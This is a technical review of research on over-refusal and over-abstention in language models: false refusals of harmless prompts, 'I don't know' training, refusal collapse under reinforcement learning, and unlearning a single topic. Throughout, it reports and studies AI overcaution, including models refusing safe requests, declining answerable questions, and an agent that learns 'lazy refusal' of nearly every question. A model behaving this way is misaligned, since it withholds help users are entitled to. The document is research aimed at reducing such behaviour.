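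Removing the refusal statement raised the model's answer rate on safe XSTest prompts from 39% to 71%. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 49% to 75%, and the Gemma and Qwen models also improved. Response length doesn't explain the gains, because when the researchers cut the reasons to a single sentence, about as long as the refusals, the models still answered far more harmless prompts than those trained on refusals alone.

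The most surprising result came from the opening "Thank you for asking!", which contains no refusal but increased false refusals nearly as much as "I'm sorry, but I cannot". A likely reason is that it appeared only in the safety responses. Once an alarming word prompts the model to produce that opening, the most likely continuation is an explanation of why the request is dangerous. Varying the refusal's wording helped, which fits this account, but it still left more false refusals than removing the statement.

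Safety barely changed. The reasons-only Llama model answered 6% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts, up from 2%. But across four tests that include attempts to trick a model into complying, it gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 21% for the model trained on refusals with reasons. Mistral's figures were 15% and 16%. Naming the requested act reduced false refusals further but weakened safety slightly more. Mistral then answered 8% of the MaliciousInstruct prompts, compared with none when its training responses began with a refusal.

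The same paper includes the most direct test of whether individual words matter. The researchers chose "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot" and trained a model for each. They put a refusal statement only in responses to prompts containing the chosen word, about 51 of the 256, and gave reasons alone in the rest. The "shoot" model answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, against 88% for the reasons-only model, while its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed. The models trained for those three words showed smaller effects on their own words, between 6 and 12 percentage points, with 50 questions per word. The "money" result is poor evidence because, although that model answered 36% of the money questions, down from 60%, the other four models also fell to 42%.

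Together, the experiments support a broader version of the lexical account. Subjects, question formats and stock openings in the responses can trigger refusals, as single words can.

### Comparing the remedies

Most remedies change the training data. The table compares each remedy with similar safety training that lacked it, giving percentages before and after. The studies used different tests and judges, so changes within a row are more informative than differences between rows.

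| Remedy | Source | Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast examples made from the refused prompts | Xue and colleagues | "Uncensored" Llama 3 | 57.2 → 21.1 (Koala) | 1.4 → 8.0 (SORRY-Bench) |
| Contrast examples from XSTest | Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 18 → 18 (mean of four tests) | 7 → 9 (five tests) |
| Contrastive refinement | Lu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 18 → 8.5 (mean of four tests) | 7 → 9 (five tests) |
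| Reasons without a refusal statement | *Refuse without Refusal* | Llama-3.1-8B | 61 → 29 (XSTest) | 2 → 6 (MaliciousInstruct) |
| Reasoned answers | *FalseReject* | Llama-3-8B | 55 → 35 (OR-Bench, hard prompts) | 5.3 → 4.4 (SORRY-Bench) |

#### Contrast examples

Lu and colleagues added contrast examples based on safe XSTest prompts to the training mixture and found little benefit. XSTest was now part of the training data, so the refusal rates here are averages over four other sets of harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B's rate stayed at 18%. Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 28% to about 23%, with no change in its safety.

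Xue and colleagues had much better results when they replaced the 22,000 Alpaca instructions with 248 examples made from their own harmful training prompts. Refusals of maths problems fell from 95.8% to 1.0%. But the model answered 2 to 7 percentage points more of the prompts in three sets of harmful requests, and it still refused 21.1% of the Koala questions, compared with 5.0% before any safety training.

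The closeness of the match probably explains why only one set of contrast examples worked. When Xue and colleagues made their examples from looser paraphrases, the model refused 55% to 60% of Koala questions, about as many as with Alpaca. The invention experiment on Tülu 3 is consistent with this, since the true questions that corrected the model's habit had the same format as the false ones.

Closely matched examples can therefore remove many false refusals, but they often make the model somewhat less safe. The loss of safety was larger when Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Refusals fell from 67% to 18% on 100 harmless prompts, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts that the model answered rose from 8% to 25%. The invention questions showed no such tradeoff, perhaps because it is easier to tell a true premise from a false one than a harmless request from a disguised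 threat.

#### Contrastive refinement

Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of prompt inside the model before teaching it to refuse. They began with an approximation for how one training step on prompt $x$ changes the model's response to another prompt, $x'$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $y$ is the first word of a refusal, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the error that the training step corrects. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in log-probability. The important term is $\mathcal{K}$, which measures how much the weight changes that affect the response to $x$ also affect the response to $x'$. If $\mathcal{K}$ is close to zero, learning to refuse a threat barely changes the response to the question about Python.

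They estimated $\mathcal{K}$ on small samples of prompts and found that it was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. Ordinary safety training barely changed it. They therefore added a stage before safety training that used 250 safe XSTest prompts and 500 harmful prompts, without any responses to imitate. This stage adjusted the model's earlier layers to push the activations for the two groups apart. They then ran safety training as usual.

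The extra stage cut Llama-3-8B's average refusal rate on the four sets of harmless prompts from 18% to 8.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 28% to 12%. Safety changed by no more than two percentage points in either model, so the extra stage came closer than the contrast examples did to reducing false refusals without changing safety. General ability declined, at least for Llama. Its accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on one set of science questions and from 56% to 51% on another, and a language-model judge rated its answers better than those of the ordinary safety-trained model only 46% of the time.

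#### Reasoned answers

*FalseReject* supplies training prompts that look dangerous but have a safe interpretation. Each response describes the safe and unsafe interpretations, then answers the safe one in detail and explains the concern about the unsafe one.

The researchers compared models trained only on examples from Tülu 3's mixture with models also trained on these responses. Outright refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 55% to 35% for Llama-3-8B and from 47% to 23% for Qwen2.5-7B, and safety scores improved slightly. On the project's own test prompts, refusals fell to about 1% in both models. The gap suggests that the models learned the style of the project's prompts better than the general distinction between safe and unsafe requests. The comparison models were also trained on some safety data, since Tülu 3's mixture contains CoCoNot.

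These results appear to show fewer false refusals with no loss of safety, though some of the improvement in *FalseReject* may be refusals turning into hedging. The judge counted a safe partial answer as a success for both harmless and harmful prompts, so a model that gave a cautious half-answer to everything could score well on both. *Refuse without Refusal* used a stricter rule for harmless prompts and counted evasive or overcautious replies as refusals.

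For models trained to write out their reasoning, the reasoned answers mainly made models safer, without the usual rise in outright refusals. Llama-3-8B trained only on worked solutions to general problems rarely refused anything and replied safely to just 17% of AdvBench prompts. Adding the *FalseReject* examples raised this to 100%, and the model still refused almost no harmless prompts.

#### Refusal tokens

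Neel Jain and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *Refusal Tokens* (2024), training the model with special tokens that mark refusals so that a developer can adjust how readily it refuses without retraining it. *FalseReject* notes that this method doesn't directly address false refusals. An adjustable threshold is useful if a hospital and a children's tutoring service want different settings, but it mostly trades false refusals for answers to harmful requests, or the reverse. If the model is more likely to refuse a question about killing a Python process than a politely worded request for poison, no single threshold will allow the first and block the second. Separate tokens for different categories of refusal would help only if the model assigned the two requests to different categories.

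## Training models to say they do not know

Knowledge refusals are harder to teach than most safety refusals because the right response depends on which questions the particular model can answer correctly. Developers therefore have to test a model before writing its training examples.

Ordinary fine-tuning can encourage guessing because its examples answer every question in full, including questions about facts the model never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *R-Tuning* and proposed building the training data from the model's own mistakes.

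### Relabelling the model's failures

The developer asks the model a large set of questions with known answers and turns each question into a training example. The target response is the model's own answer if it was correct and "I don't know" if it was wrong. The developer then fine-tunes the model on both kinds of example.

The main version of *R-Tuning* instead keeps the correct answer in every example and adds a follow-up question about whether the model is sure, with "I am sure" or "I am unsure" as the response. The model learns to attach a warning to doubtful answers, and the developer can decide later which ones to withhold. Replacing the answer was a variant in that paper, but it became the standard method in later work. Another variant works without an answer key. The researchers asked the model each question ten times and marked the half of the questions with the most varied replies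 as unsure.

Zhang, Diao and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks. They used R-Tuning to train three models, with 3 to 13 billion weights, on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth. The models did better on the sixth than copies fine-tuned on ordinary answers. When the researchers trained on a single dataset and tested on subjects left out of training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. On one dataset, the largest model gained 13 points, while the 7-billion-weight model lost 3.5.

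Results on one unseen dataset are weak evidence of a general skill. The score was also average precision, which doesn't measure over-abstention. It is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model could rank its answers perfectly and still decline half the questions it knows if the developer set the confidence cut-off too high.

### Why relabelling causes over-abstention

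*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which relabelling cut a model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 45.1% to 28.6%. The paper traces such losses to two conflicts in the training data.

They call one of them static conflict. Suppose a developer asks a model ten times for the birth year of each of two minor composers. The model gets one right six times and the other four times. With a pass mark of one half, the first question keeps its answer and the second becomes "I don't know", although the model knows about as much in both cases. If it can't tell the two questions apart, it has to give both the same chance of refusal, $r$. The part of the training loss that depends on $r$ is then

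$$L(r) = -\ln(1-r) - \ln r$$

which is smallest at $r = 1/2$. If a group of indistinguishable questions contains $k$ refusals and $m$ answers, the best value is $r = k/(k+m)$. Zhu and colleagues trained on four refusals for every answer, which would put $r$ at 80%. A model that always picks its most probable response, as theirs did in testing, would then decline every question in the group. Real models can usually separate questions to some extent, so this is the extreme case.

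To see how common such pairs are, the researchers compared the model's internal activations for the two kinds of question. Across several models and datasets, a substantial share of the relabelled questions had activations very similar to those of a question that kept its answer.

The other problem, dynamic conflict, arises because the labels are based on what the model could answer before training, and training changes what it can answer. Zhu and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, then tested it again on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Of the questions where the model had originally assigned the correct option a probability below 50%, that probability rose on 69%. Labeling those questions "I don't know" would teach the model to withhold answers it was getting better at giving.

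The 69% probably exaggerates the problem, since it includes questions where the chance of the right option rose only slightly, say from 20% to 22%. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, only 12% to 23% of the failed questions improved.

Their method, CRaFT, removes both kinds of conflict by discarding examples. It drops failed questions that improved in the trial run. From the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent replies and the failed questions with the least consistent ones. Both composers would probably disappear from the data, as would many questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Users arguably most need the model to catch those confident errors.

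Each cell in the table gives the percentage of questions Llama-3-8B answered correctly, then the percentage it answered wrongly. The model declined the rest. The researchers trained one set of models on MMLU and tested it on MMLU and ARC. They trained another set on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| Test | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Relabelling | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
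| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 69.5 / 30.5 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 |
| ARC (new to the model) | 80.6 / 19.5 | 80.3 / 19.7 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 55.0 / 38.1 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 |
| Natural Questions (new to the model) | 40.3 / 59.7 | 21.0 / 48.5 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT doesn't cure over-abstention in the ordinary sense. Across the two models in the study, it gave fewer correct answers than plain relabelling in seven of eight comparisons. It did better on a score that the researchers devised, which works out as

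$$\text{score} = c - w\,\frac{c_0}{w_0}$$

where $c$ and $w$ are the shares of correct and wrong answers and $c_0$ and $w_0$ are the original model's shares. A model that declined questions at random would lose correct and wrong answers in the same proportion and score zero, so the score measures how well a model chooses what to decline. On MMLU, CRaFT scored 34.0 and plain relabelling 20.4.

On Natural Questions, the two methods scored 0.4 and −0.1. Measured against the original model, neither did better there than random refusal, which is evidence against a transferable skill. However, most of the loss in correct answers there came from fine-tuning on trivia at all. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of questions, without relabelling, serves as a neutral control, and it reduced correct answers on Natural Questions from 40.3% to 21.0%. Relabelling reduced them by only another 3.8 points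 and removed nearly half of the remaining wrong answers. On TriviaQA itself, relabelling accounted for a little under half of the loss.

### Does abstention transfer?

Later studies trained models to abstain and tested them on other kinds of question. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, on a model with 3 billion weights. The unanswerable questions included maths problems with a missing condition, and the model had to decline and say what was missing. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used TimeQA, a set of questions that depend on dates. One question is who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967, but the source shows that she had divorced in 1965.

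*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested models that other groups trained. Its benchmark has 700 questions about the video game Minecraft that an older copy of the game's wiki can answer, and 300 about features added after that copy, such as the protection that copper horse armor gives. The model gets five passages from the older copy with each question. When the question is about a later feature, the model should admit that the information is missing. Replying that copper horse armor doesn't exist counts as a failure, because the model has no way of knowing that.

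In the table, the arrows run from the original model to the trained one.

| Training | Test | Unanswerable questions declined | Effect on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | DeclineCraft | 35.7% → 89.3% | Accuracy 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Abstain-R1 | DeclineCraft | 35.7% → 87.7% | Accuracy 49.1% → 44.9% |
| Abstain-R1 | Abstain-QA | 30.0% → 40.1% | Declined 15.3% → 16.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | SelfAware | 82.3% → 91.4% | Not reported |
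| TimeQA, supervised, 7B model | SQuAD | 12.6% → 69.4% | Declined 19 → 330 questions |
| TimeQA, supervised, 7B model | MMLU | 7.1% → 17.4% | Declined 60 → 92 questions |
| TimeQA, supervised, 7B model | HellaSwag | 2.9% → 13.8% | Declined 44 → 134 questions |
| TimeQA, reinforcement learning, 1.5B model | SQuAD | 82.7% → 0.7% | Declined 1,047 → 4 questions |

#### Trust-Align

Trust-Align trains a model to answer only from documents supplied with the question and to abstain otherwise. The 3-billion-weight version attempted just 43.6% of the answerable Minecraft questions. A version with 7 billion weights attempted 42.7%, and its accuracy fell from 57.9% to 24.5%. The benchmark also accepts answers from memory, which Trust-Align trains the model not to give. But this mismatch can't explain most of the refusals. The search system found the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable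 questions, and a model that followed Trust-Align's rule perfectly would have attempted about that many.

The trained model also chose poorly which questions to decline. The original model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 43.2% on the questions that the Trust-Align model declined, compared with 49.1% on all answerable questions. The declined questions were somewhat harder on average, but the original model could have answered a large share of them.

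An instruction alone can have a similar effect. Thakur and colleagues gave six models without such training one passage per question and told them to answer only from that passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions in a sample and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. Many of the refusals on answerable questions followed the instruction correctly, because the single passage often lacked the answer.

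#### Abstain-R1

Abstain-R1 lost much less accuracy on the Minecraft questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Most of its gain in correct abstention came from its prompt. The model needs its own prompt template, which tells it how to set out a reply. With the same template, the original Qwen model declined 75.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of the answerable ones. Training therefore raised correct abstention by 12 points and reduced attempts at answerable questions by about three, a much better trade-off than Trust-Align's.

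The gains on Abstain-QA and SelfAware, neither of which was in the training data, also suggest some transfer. On Abstain-QA, refusals rose by ten points on questions the model should refuse and by 1.5 points on questions it should answer. The SelfAware result is weaker evidence because the paper reports results only for the unanswerable questions, and a model that had become more reluctant to answer any question would show the same rise.

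A control in the paper makes over-abstention look more serious. On a test drawn largely from the same sources as the training data, Abstain-R1 said "I don't know" to 20.4% of answerable questions, only slightly more than the original model's 18.8%. But a copy trained without the unanswerable questions did so for only 0.5% and answered 67.5% correctly, against Abstain-R1's 57.2%. By that comparison, the abstention examples added about 20 points of over-abstention. The true effect is probably between these two estimates, because the copy isn't quite a neutral baseline. It had learned to treat every question as answerable, and it declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

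#### TimeQA

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is difficult to generalize, but their results vary widely by test. After supervised training on the easier half of TimeQA, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly declined 869 more SQuAD questions and wrongly declined 311 more. SQuAD questions, like those in TimeQA, are about a supplied passage. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a text, it correctly declined 26 more questions and wrongly declined 90 more. The model declined more often on both tests, but its ability to pick the right questions to decline seems to have carried over mainly to the test that resembled the training data.

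By contrast, a smaller version with 1.5 billion weights declined fewer SQuAD questions, both answerable and unanswerable, after the same training. Reinforcement learning then nearly eliminated abstention, even though it rewarded declining unanswerable questions.

#### Abstention that depends on an instruction

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in which abstention did not transfer. Half of their training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer, and half didn't. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

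A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces. If the model never declined without the instruction, the grader had no refusals to reward on those prompts. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the text that an operator places before every conversation. The result is reassuring for operators worried about over-abstention, because leaving out the instruction stopped the model from abstaining.

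Caution did appear to spread in the researchers' main experiments. Their Qwen3-4B model declined about 30% of the requests in FactScore, a test of long factual answers, and the average number of claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0. The researchers attribute this to training on short questions, but the training also included long answers, which earned the main reward only if a judge found every claim supported. A refusal makes no claims to check, so the model could have learned directly that declining a long question was safe, rather than carrying over caution from short questions.

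All these tests use factual questions or puzzles, so they can't show whether learning to say "I don't know" also makes a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. That depends partly on how much the two kinds of refusal rely on the same mechanisms inside the model.

### When always abstaining wins

In reinforcement learning, the developer sets a price for each outcome. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's answer is correct, and let $R_c$, $R_w$ and $R_a$ be the rewards for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. Answering earns $pR_c + (1-p)R_w$ on average, which beats abstaining when

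$$p > \frac{R_a - R_w}{R_c - R_w}$$

Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for a refusal, so answering earns more on average than refusing only when the chance of being correct is above 10%. If a wrong answer scored -1 and a refusal scored 0, that threshold would be 50%.

Their results roughly follow the formula. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 2.7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, far below break-even, and after training it gave no answer to about 85% of the questions. On TriviaQA, where it started at 33.7%, it still answered about three-quarters. Their other model learned to decline early in training. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA dropped within the first 40 steps, and its correct answers increased substantially only after that.

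Even a very small reward for abstaining can make a model decline almost every question, although by this reasoning it should decline only the nearly hopeless ones. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With no reward for abstaining, the agent answered 49.3% of questions correctly and declined 1.7%. With a reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it declined 99.9% and answered none correctly.

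The break-even chance in that scheme is 5%, and the agent could evidently learn to do about ten times better. Average reward alone therefore doesn't explain the collapse. The researchers put it down to "lazy refusal", since declining is easier than carrying out a search. The training algorithm probably made this worse. Like most of the reinforcement-learning studies here, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at each question and scores each attempt against the others:

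$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The update makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at a question. Seven give wrong answers and earn 0, and one declines and earns 0.05. The mean is 0.00625 and the standard deviation is about 0.0165, so the refusal gets a score of about 2.65. The score would be the same if the reward for declining were 1, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward. Whenever no attempt succeeds, the update therefore reinforces declining for a small reward as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer.

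Such groups are likely common early on, when the agent can barely search. Once it declines on all eight attempts, the rewards are identical, so every score is zero and the question no longer trains it to try. The agent could get stuck declining well before it learned to answer half the questions.

The model's starting point made a large difference. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers also fine-tuned a copy on 5,000 worked examples of searching. With a reward of 0.2 for abstaining, this copy declined 23.9% of questions and answered 48.8% correctly. Without the worked examples, the model trained with the same reward declined 92.1% and answered none correctly.

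The mix of questions can cause a collapse too. In the TimeQA study, a perfect answer earned 2 points, a correct abstention 1 and any other abstention 0. If a share $u$ of the questions is unanswerable and the model can't identify them, always declining earns an average of $u$ points per question. Always answering earns $2(1-u)a$, where $a$ is the model's accuracy on the answerable questions. Unanswerable questions made up 12.4% of the easier half of TimeQA, so always answering scores higher there if accuracy exceeds about 7%. If half the questions were unanswerable, accuracy would have to exceed 50%. Partial credit for near misses lowers both thresholds a little.

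In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the model largely ignored abstention with the original mix and declined everything when half the questions were unanswerable. Its exact-match accuracy on the original test was 43%, between the two thresholds. The first threshold also helps explain why reinforcement learning nearly eliminated abstention on SQuAD.

### Repairs

#### Penalizing needless abstention

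The simplest fix is to penalize the model for declining to answer a question that has an answer. Liang and colleagues deducted a full point for this. They gave 0.3 points for declining an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing.

Suppose a model would answer half of answerable questions correctly and its explanations are always right. With the full-point penalty, declining raises its expected reward only if it estimates that the question is at least 60% likely to be unanswerable. Without the penalty, the threshold is 33%. In training, over-abstention fell as expected, from 36.2% with no penalty to 22.8% with half a point and 20.4% with a full point. Refusals of unanswerable questions were also highest with no penalty, at 82.4%, and fell to 68.1% with the full penalty.

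#### Adapting the reward to the question

A fixed reward treats an easy question and a nearly impossible one alike. *To Answer or to Abstain* varies the reward instead. The researchers estimated the chance $p$ that a model trained without abstention would answer each training question correctly, treating anything below 5% as 5%. They then set the basic reward for declining at

$$R_a = 1 - p^{\gamma}$$

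where $\gamma$, which they call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.2$, declining earns 0.45 on a question with a 5% chance of success, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. Answering becomes the better choice above about 25%. At $\gamma = 1$ the threshold is 50%, so a lower value makes the model bolder.

A second adjustment guards against collapse. At each training step, the system compares the share of refusals with the share predicted from the estimates. If the model refuses too often, the reward for refusing drops, approaching −1 as refusals approach 100%. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward rises.

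With $\gamma = 0.2$ and no worked examples, the agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and declined 24.6%, whereas with the fixed reward of 0.05 it had declined almost every question. The copy that started from worked examples did better, with 52.9% correct and 27.9% wrong. Training with no reward for abstaining gave 55.2% correct and 43.6% wrong, so this copy avoided about seven wrong answers for each correct one lost. It also gave more correct answers than the copy with a fixed reward of 0.2, with almost the same share of wrong ones.

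The evidence comes from one fairly small model, tested on the same three benchmarks that supplied its training questions. The method needs an extra run to estimate $p$, and developers still have to choose $\gamma$ by trial and error. The researchers also warn that a reward based on existing ability could teach models to decline questions about minority cultures and less widely used languages most often, because models tend to know less about them.

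#### Harder answerable examples

Over-abstention can also come from training data in which the answerable questions are too easy. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained a system in which one role searches for evidence and another writes the answer. The writer gets a reward of 1 for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient, or for abstaining when it isn't.

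Suppose the writer thinks the evidence is sufficient with probability $q$, and would answer correctly with probability $a$ if it is. Answering scores $qa$ on average and abstaining scores $1-q$, so answering scores higher only if $q > 1/(1+a)$. A writer that gets half its answers right when the evidence is sufficient should therefore abstain unless it is more than two-thirds sure that the evidence is sufficient. If sufficient evidence in training always looks tidy, the writer can learn to treat any messy set of documents as insufficient.

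Park and colleagues therefore added irrelevant documents to sets that did contain the answer. Because the answer is still there, abstaining earns nothing, and the model writing the response has to learn to find it. These sets serve the same purpose as contrast examples in safety training.

The full system beat the best competing method by an average of 2.0 points across seven benchmarks with one underlying model, and by 1.6 with another. The researchers switched abstention off for these tests, so the scores don't measure how often the system would needlessly decline to answer. They do suggest that the writer learned to use imperfect evidence.

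### Why developers still want this training

Some leading models still guess often. On the AA-Omniscience test, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", Artificial Analysis, November 2026). The rates in October were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...", Artificial Analysis, October 2026).

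The difference would matter to users. If two models could each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, one that guessed on 59% of the other 40 would give about 24 false answers, and one that guessed on 4% would give about two. In medicine or law, where people may act on a reply, a developer could reasonably accept some over-abstention to avoid most of those errors.

Developers need to check a low guessing rate against the share of answerable questions that the model attempts. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers and refusals, so a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. The search agent that declined 99.9% of its questions would score close to 0%.

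Some models decline most unanswerable questions and still attempt most answerable ones. On the Minecraft questions, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, with its reasoning mode off, declined 83.3% of the unanswerable ones and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Thakur and colleagues had used the same model to check their questions, which may have helped it a little. Still, Trust-Align 3B declined only six percentage points more of the unanswerable questions and attempted fewer than half as many of the answerable ones.

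## Training a model to decline one topic

Developers sometimes want a model to decline questions it could answer correctly. A person may ask a company to remove their medical history from a model, or a bank may want its assistant to discuss only banking. In the first case, the model should decline only questions about that person's medical history, so any spread of refusal to other topics is a fault. The bank's assistant needs refusal to spread to every subject except banking, including subjects missing from the training data.

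### Forget sets and retain sets

Researchers call the removal of knowledge from a trained model "unlearning". Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted material costs too much, so developers usually fine-tune it on a "forget set" of questions it should stop answering and a "retain set" of questions it should still answer, often about neighbouring subjects. Some methods only make the original answer less likely, so the model may produce gibberish or invent a different answer. Others train the model to refuse, which is a kind of abstention training.

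Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, wrote 100 forget questions about five historical subjects, including the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, a series of fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland. They added 500 retain questions on related subjects. Their method, JensUn, trains a model to reply "No idea" to forget questions and to behave like the original model on retain questions:

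$$L = \lambda_F \sum_{\text{forget}} \text{JS}(p_\theta, \text{refusal}) + \lambda_R \sum_{\text{retain}} \text{JS}(p_\theta, p_0)$$

Here $p_\theta$ stands for the trained model's next-word probabilities and $p_0$ for the original model's. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between forgetting and retaining.

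The second sum confines refusals to the target topic. If the model starts to decline a question about Apollo 13 that the original model would have answered, the sum rises and later training steps reverse the change. Contrast examples in safety training serve the same purpose, but they usually teach a particular helpful answer, while JensUn only preserves what the original model would have said, including its mistakes.

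The choice of JS also limits the damage early in training. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next word of the refusal. With the ordinary fine-tuning loss, the forget term pushes on the model's raw scores with a total strength of $2(1-q)$. With JS, the strength is

$$q(1-q)\ln\frac{1+q}{q}$$

If $q$ is 0.001, the ordinary push is about 2 and the JS push about 0.007. The model is still identical to the original at that point, so the retain term has no effect yet, and the ordinary loss makes large changes towards refusal before anything opposes them. Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with each loss, and both models lost nearly all the target knowledge. A language-model judge then compared each model's replies to general requests with the original's, where 50% would mean equal quality. The JensUn model scored 48% and the other model 36%.

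JensUn's refusals seemed to spread at first. Accuracy on retain questions fell over the first 50 training steps and did not recover until about step 175, although the model had stopped answering forget questions by step 100. A developer who stopped training at that point would have had a model that was less accurate on retain questions than one trained until accuracy recovered.

When Singh and colleagues raised the weight on the retain term, $\lambda_R$, from 0.5 to 5, accuracy on retain questions rose only from 49.2% to 50.3%, while the share of forget questions the model could still answer rose from zero to 48%.

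### Refusals near the forgotten topics

Singh and colleagues tested the JensUn model for local over-refusal by asking it 400 retain questions in ten wordings each. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4% were refusals and 0.8% were degenerate repetitions of refusal words, for a combined rate of 4.2%. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions, 0.9% for eruptions and earthquakes, 2.8% for subjects close to the Salem trials and 9.0% for subjects close to the Cod Wars. For 88.2% of the questions, none of the ten wordings drew a refusal, so the failures were concentrated in the other 47 or so, which the model failed to answer properly roughly a third of the time.

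These rates probably understate the problem because all 400 questions came from the retain data, which trained the model to answer them, though not in every wording. However, the test didn't report a refusal rate for the original model. If that model already declined some of the questions, the rates would overstate the effect of fine-tuning.

A second benchmark, on famous people, gives a better idea of what happens to neighbours that the training data don't protect, because its training and test retain sets don't overlap. After JensUn training, another small model's accuracy on the test retain questions fell from 60.8% to 42.4%. Wrong answers and refusals both lower accuracy, so extra refusals could account for anywhere from none to most of the drop. On the historical subjects, accuracy on 100 held-out retain questions fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%.

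### Covering every rephrasing and sparing the neighbours

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh et al., 2026) describes unlearning as an asymmetric generalization problem. The forget set is a short list of facts, but the model has to refuse questions about them however they are phrased. The retain set has to represent everything else the model knows, which is too much to list.

Each forgotten topic has 25 facts, and each fact is tested with several kinds of question. A direct question might ask how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question, which is used only in testing, asks about "the disaster of January 1986" without naming the shuttle. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of the question gets the model to reveal it.

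Their retain questions cover four kinds of neighbour:

- Related subjects, in 16 steps of decreasing closeness. The closest step covers other facts about the same thing, such as the year of Challenger's first flight.
- Questions with the same form, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.
- Questions that share a word, such as the depth of Challenger Deep, the lowest point in the ocean.
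- General knowledge.

The table shows results for JensUn++, their improved version of JensUn, when used to make Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster. The "narrow data" model was trained only on direct forget questions and retain questions about moderately close subjects. The last three columns show models trained on the full data minus one kind of retain question each. The first row gives the percentage of target facts that the model still revealed, and the other rows give the percentage of retain questions it answered correctly.

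| | Original | Narrow data | Full data | No same-form | No general | No shared-word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts revealed | 100 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All retain questions | 51.1 | 47.1 | 50.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 49.5 |
| Same shuttle, other facts | 44 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| Same form | 36 | 36 | 32 | 30 | 33 | 31 |
| Shared word | 70 | 70 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 68 |
| General knowledge | 86 | 87 | 88 | 86 | 86 | 85 |

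The largest effect by far is on other facts about the shuttle. The original model answered 11 of 25 such questions correctly, the fully trained model nine, and the narrowly trained model none. When asked for the date of Challenger's first flight, the narrowly trained model replied that it was unable to verify the information. Its training data contained no questions about Challenger that it should answer, so refusing every question about Challenger was fully consistent with that data.

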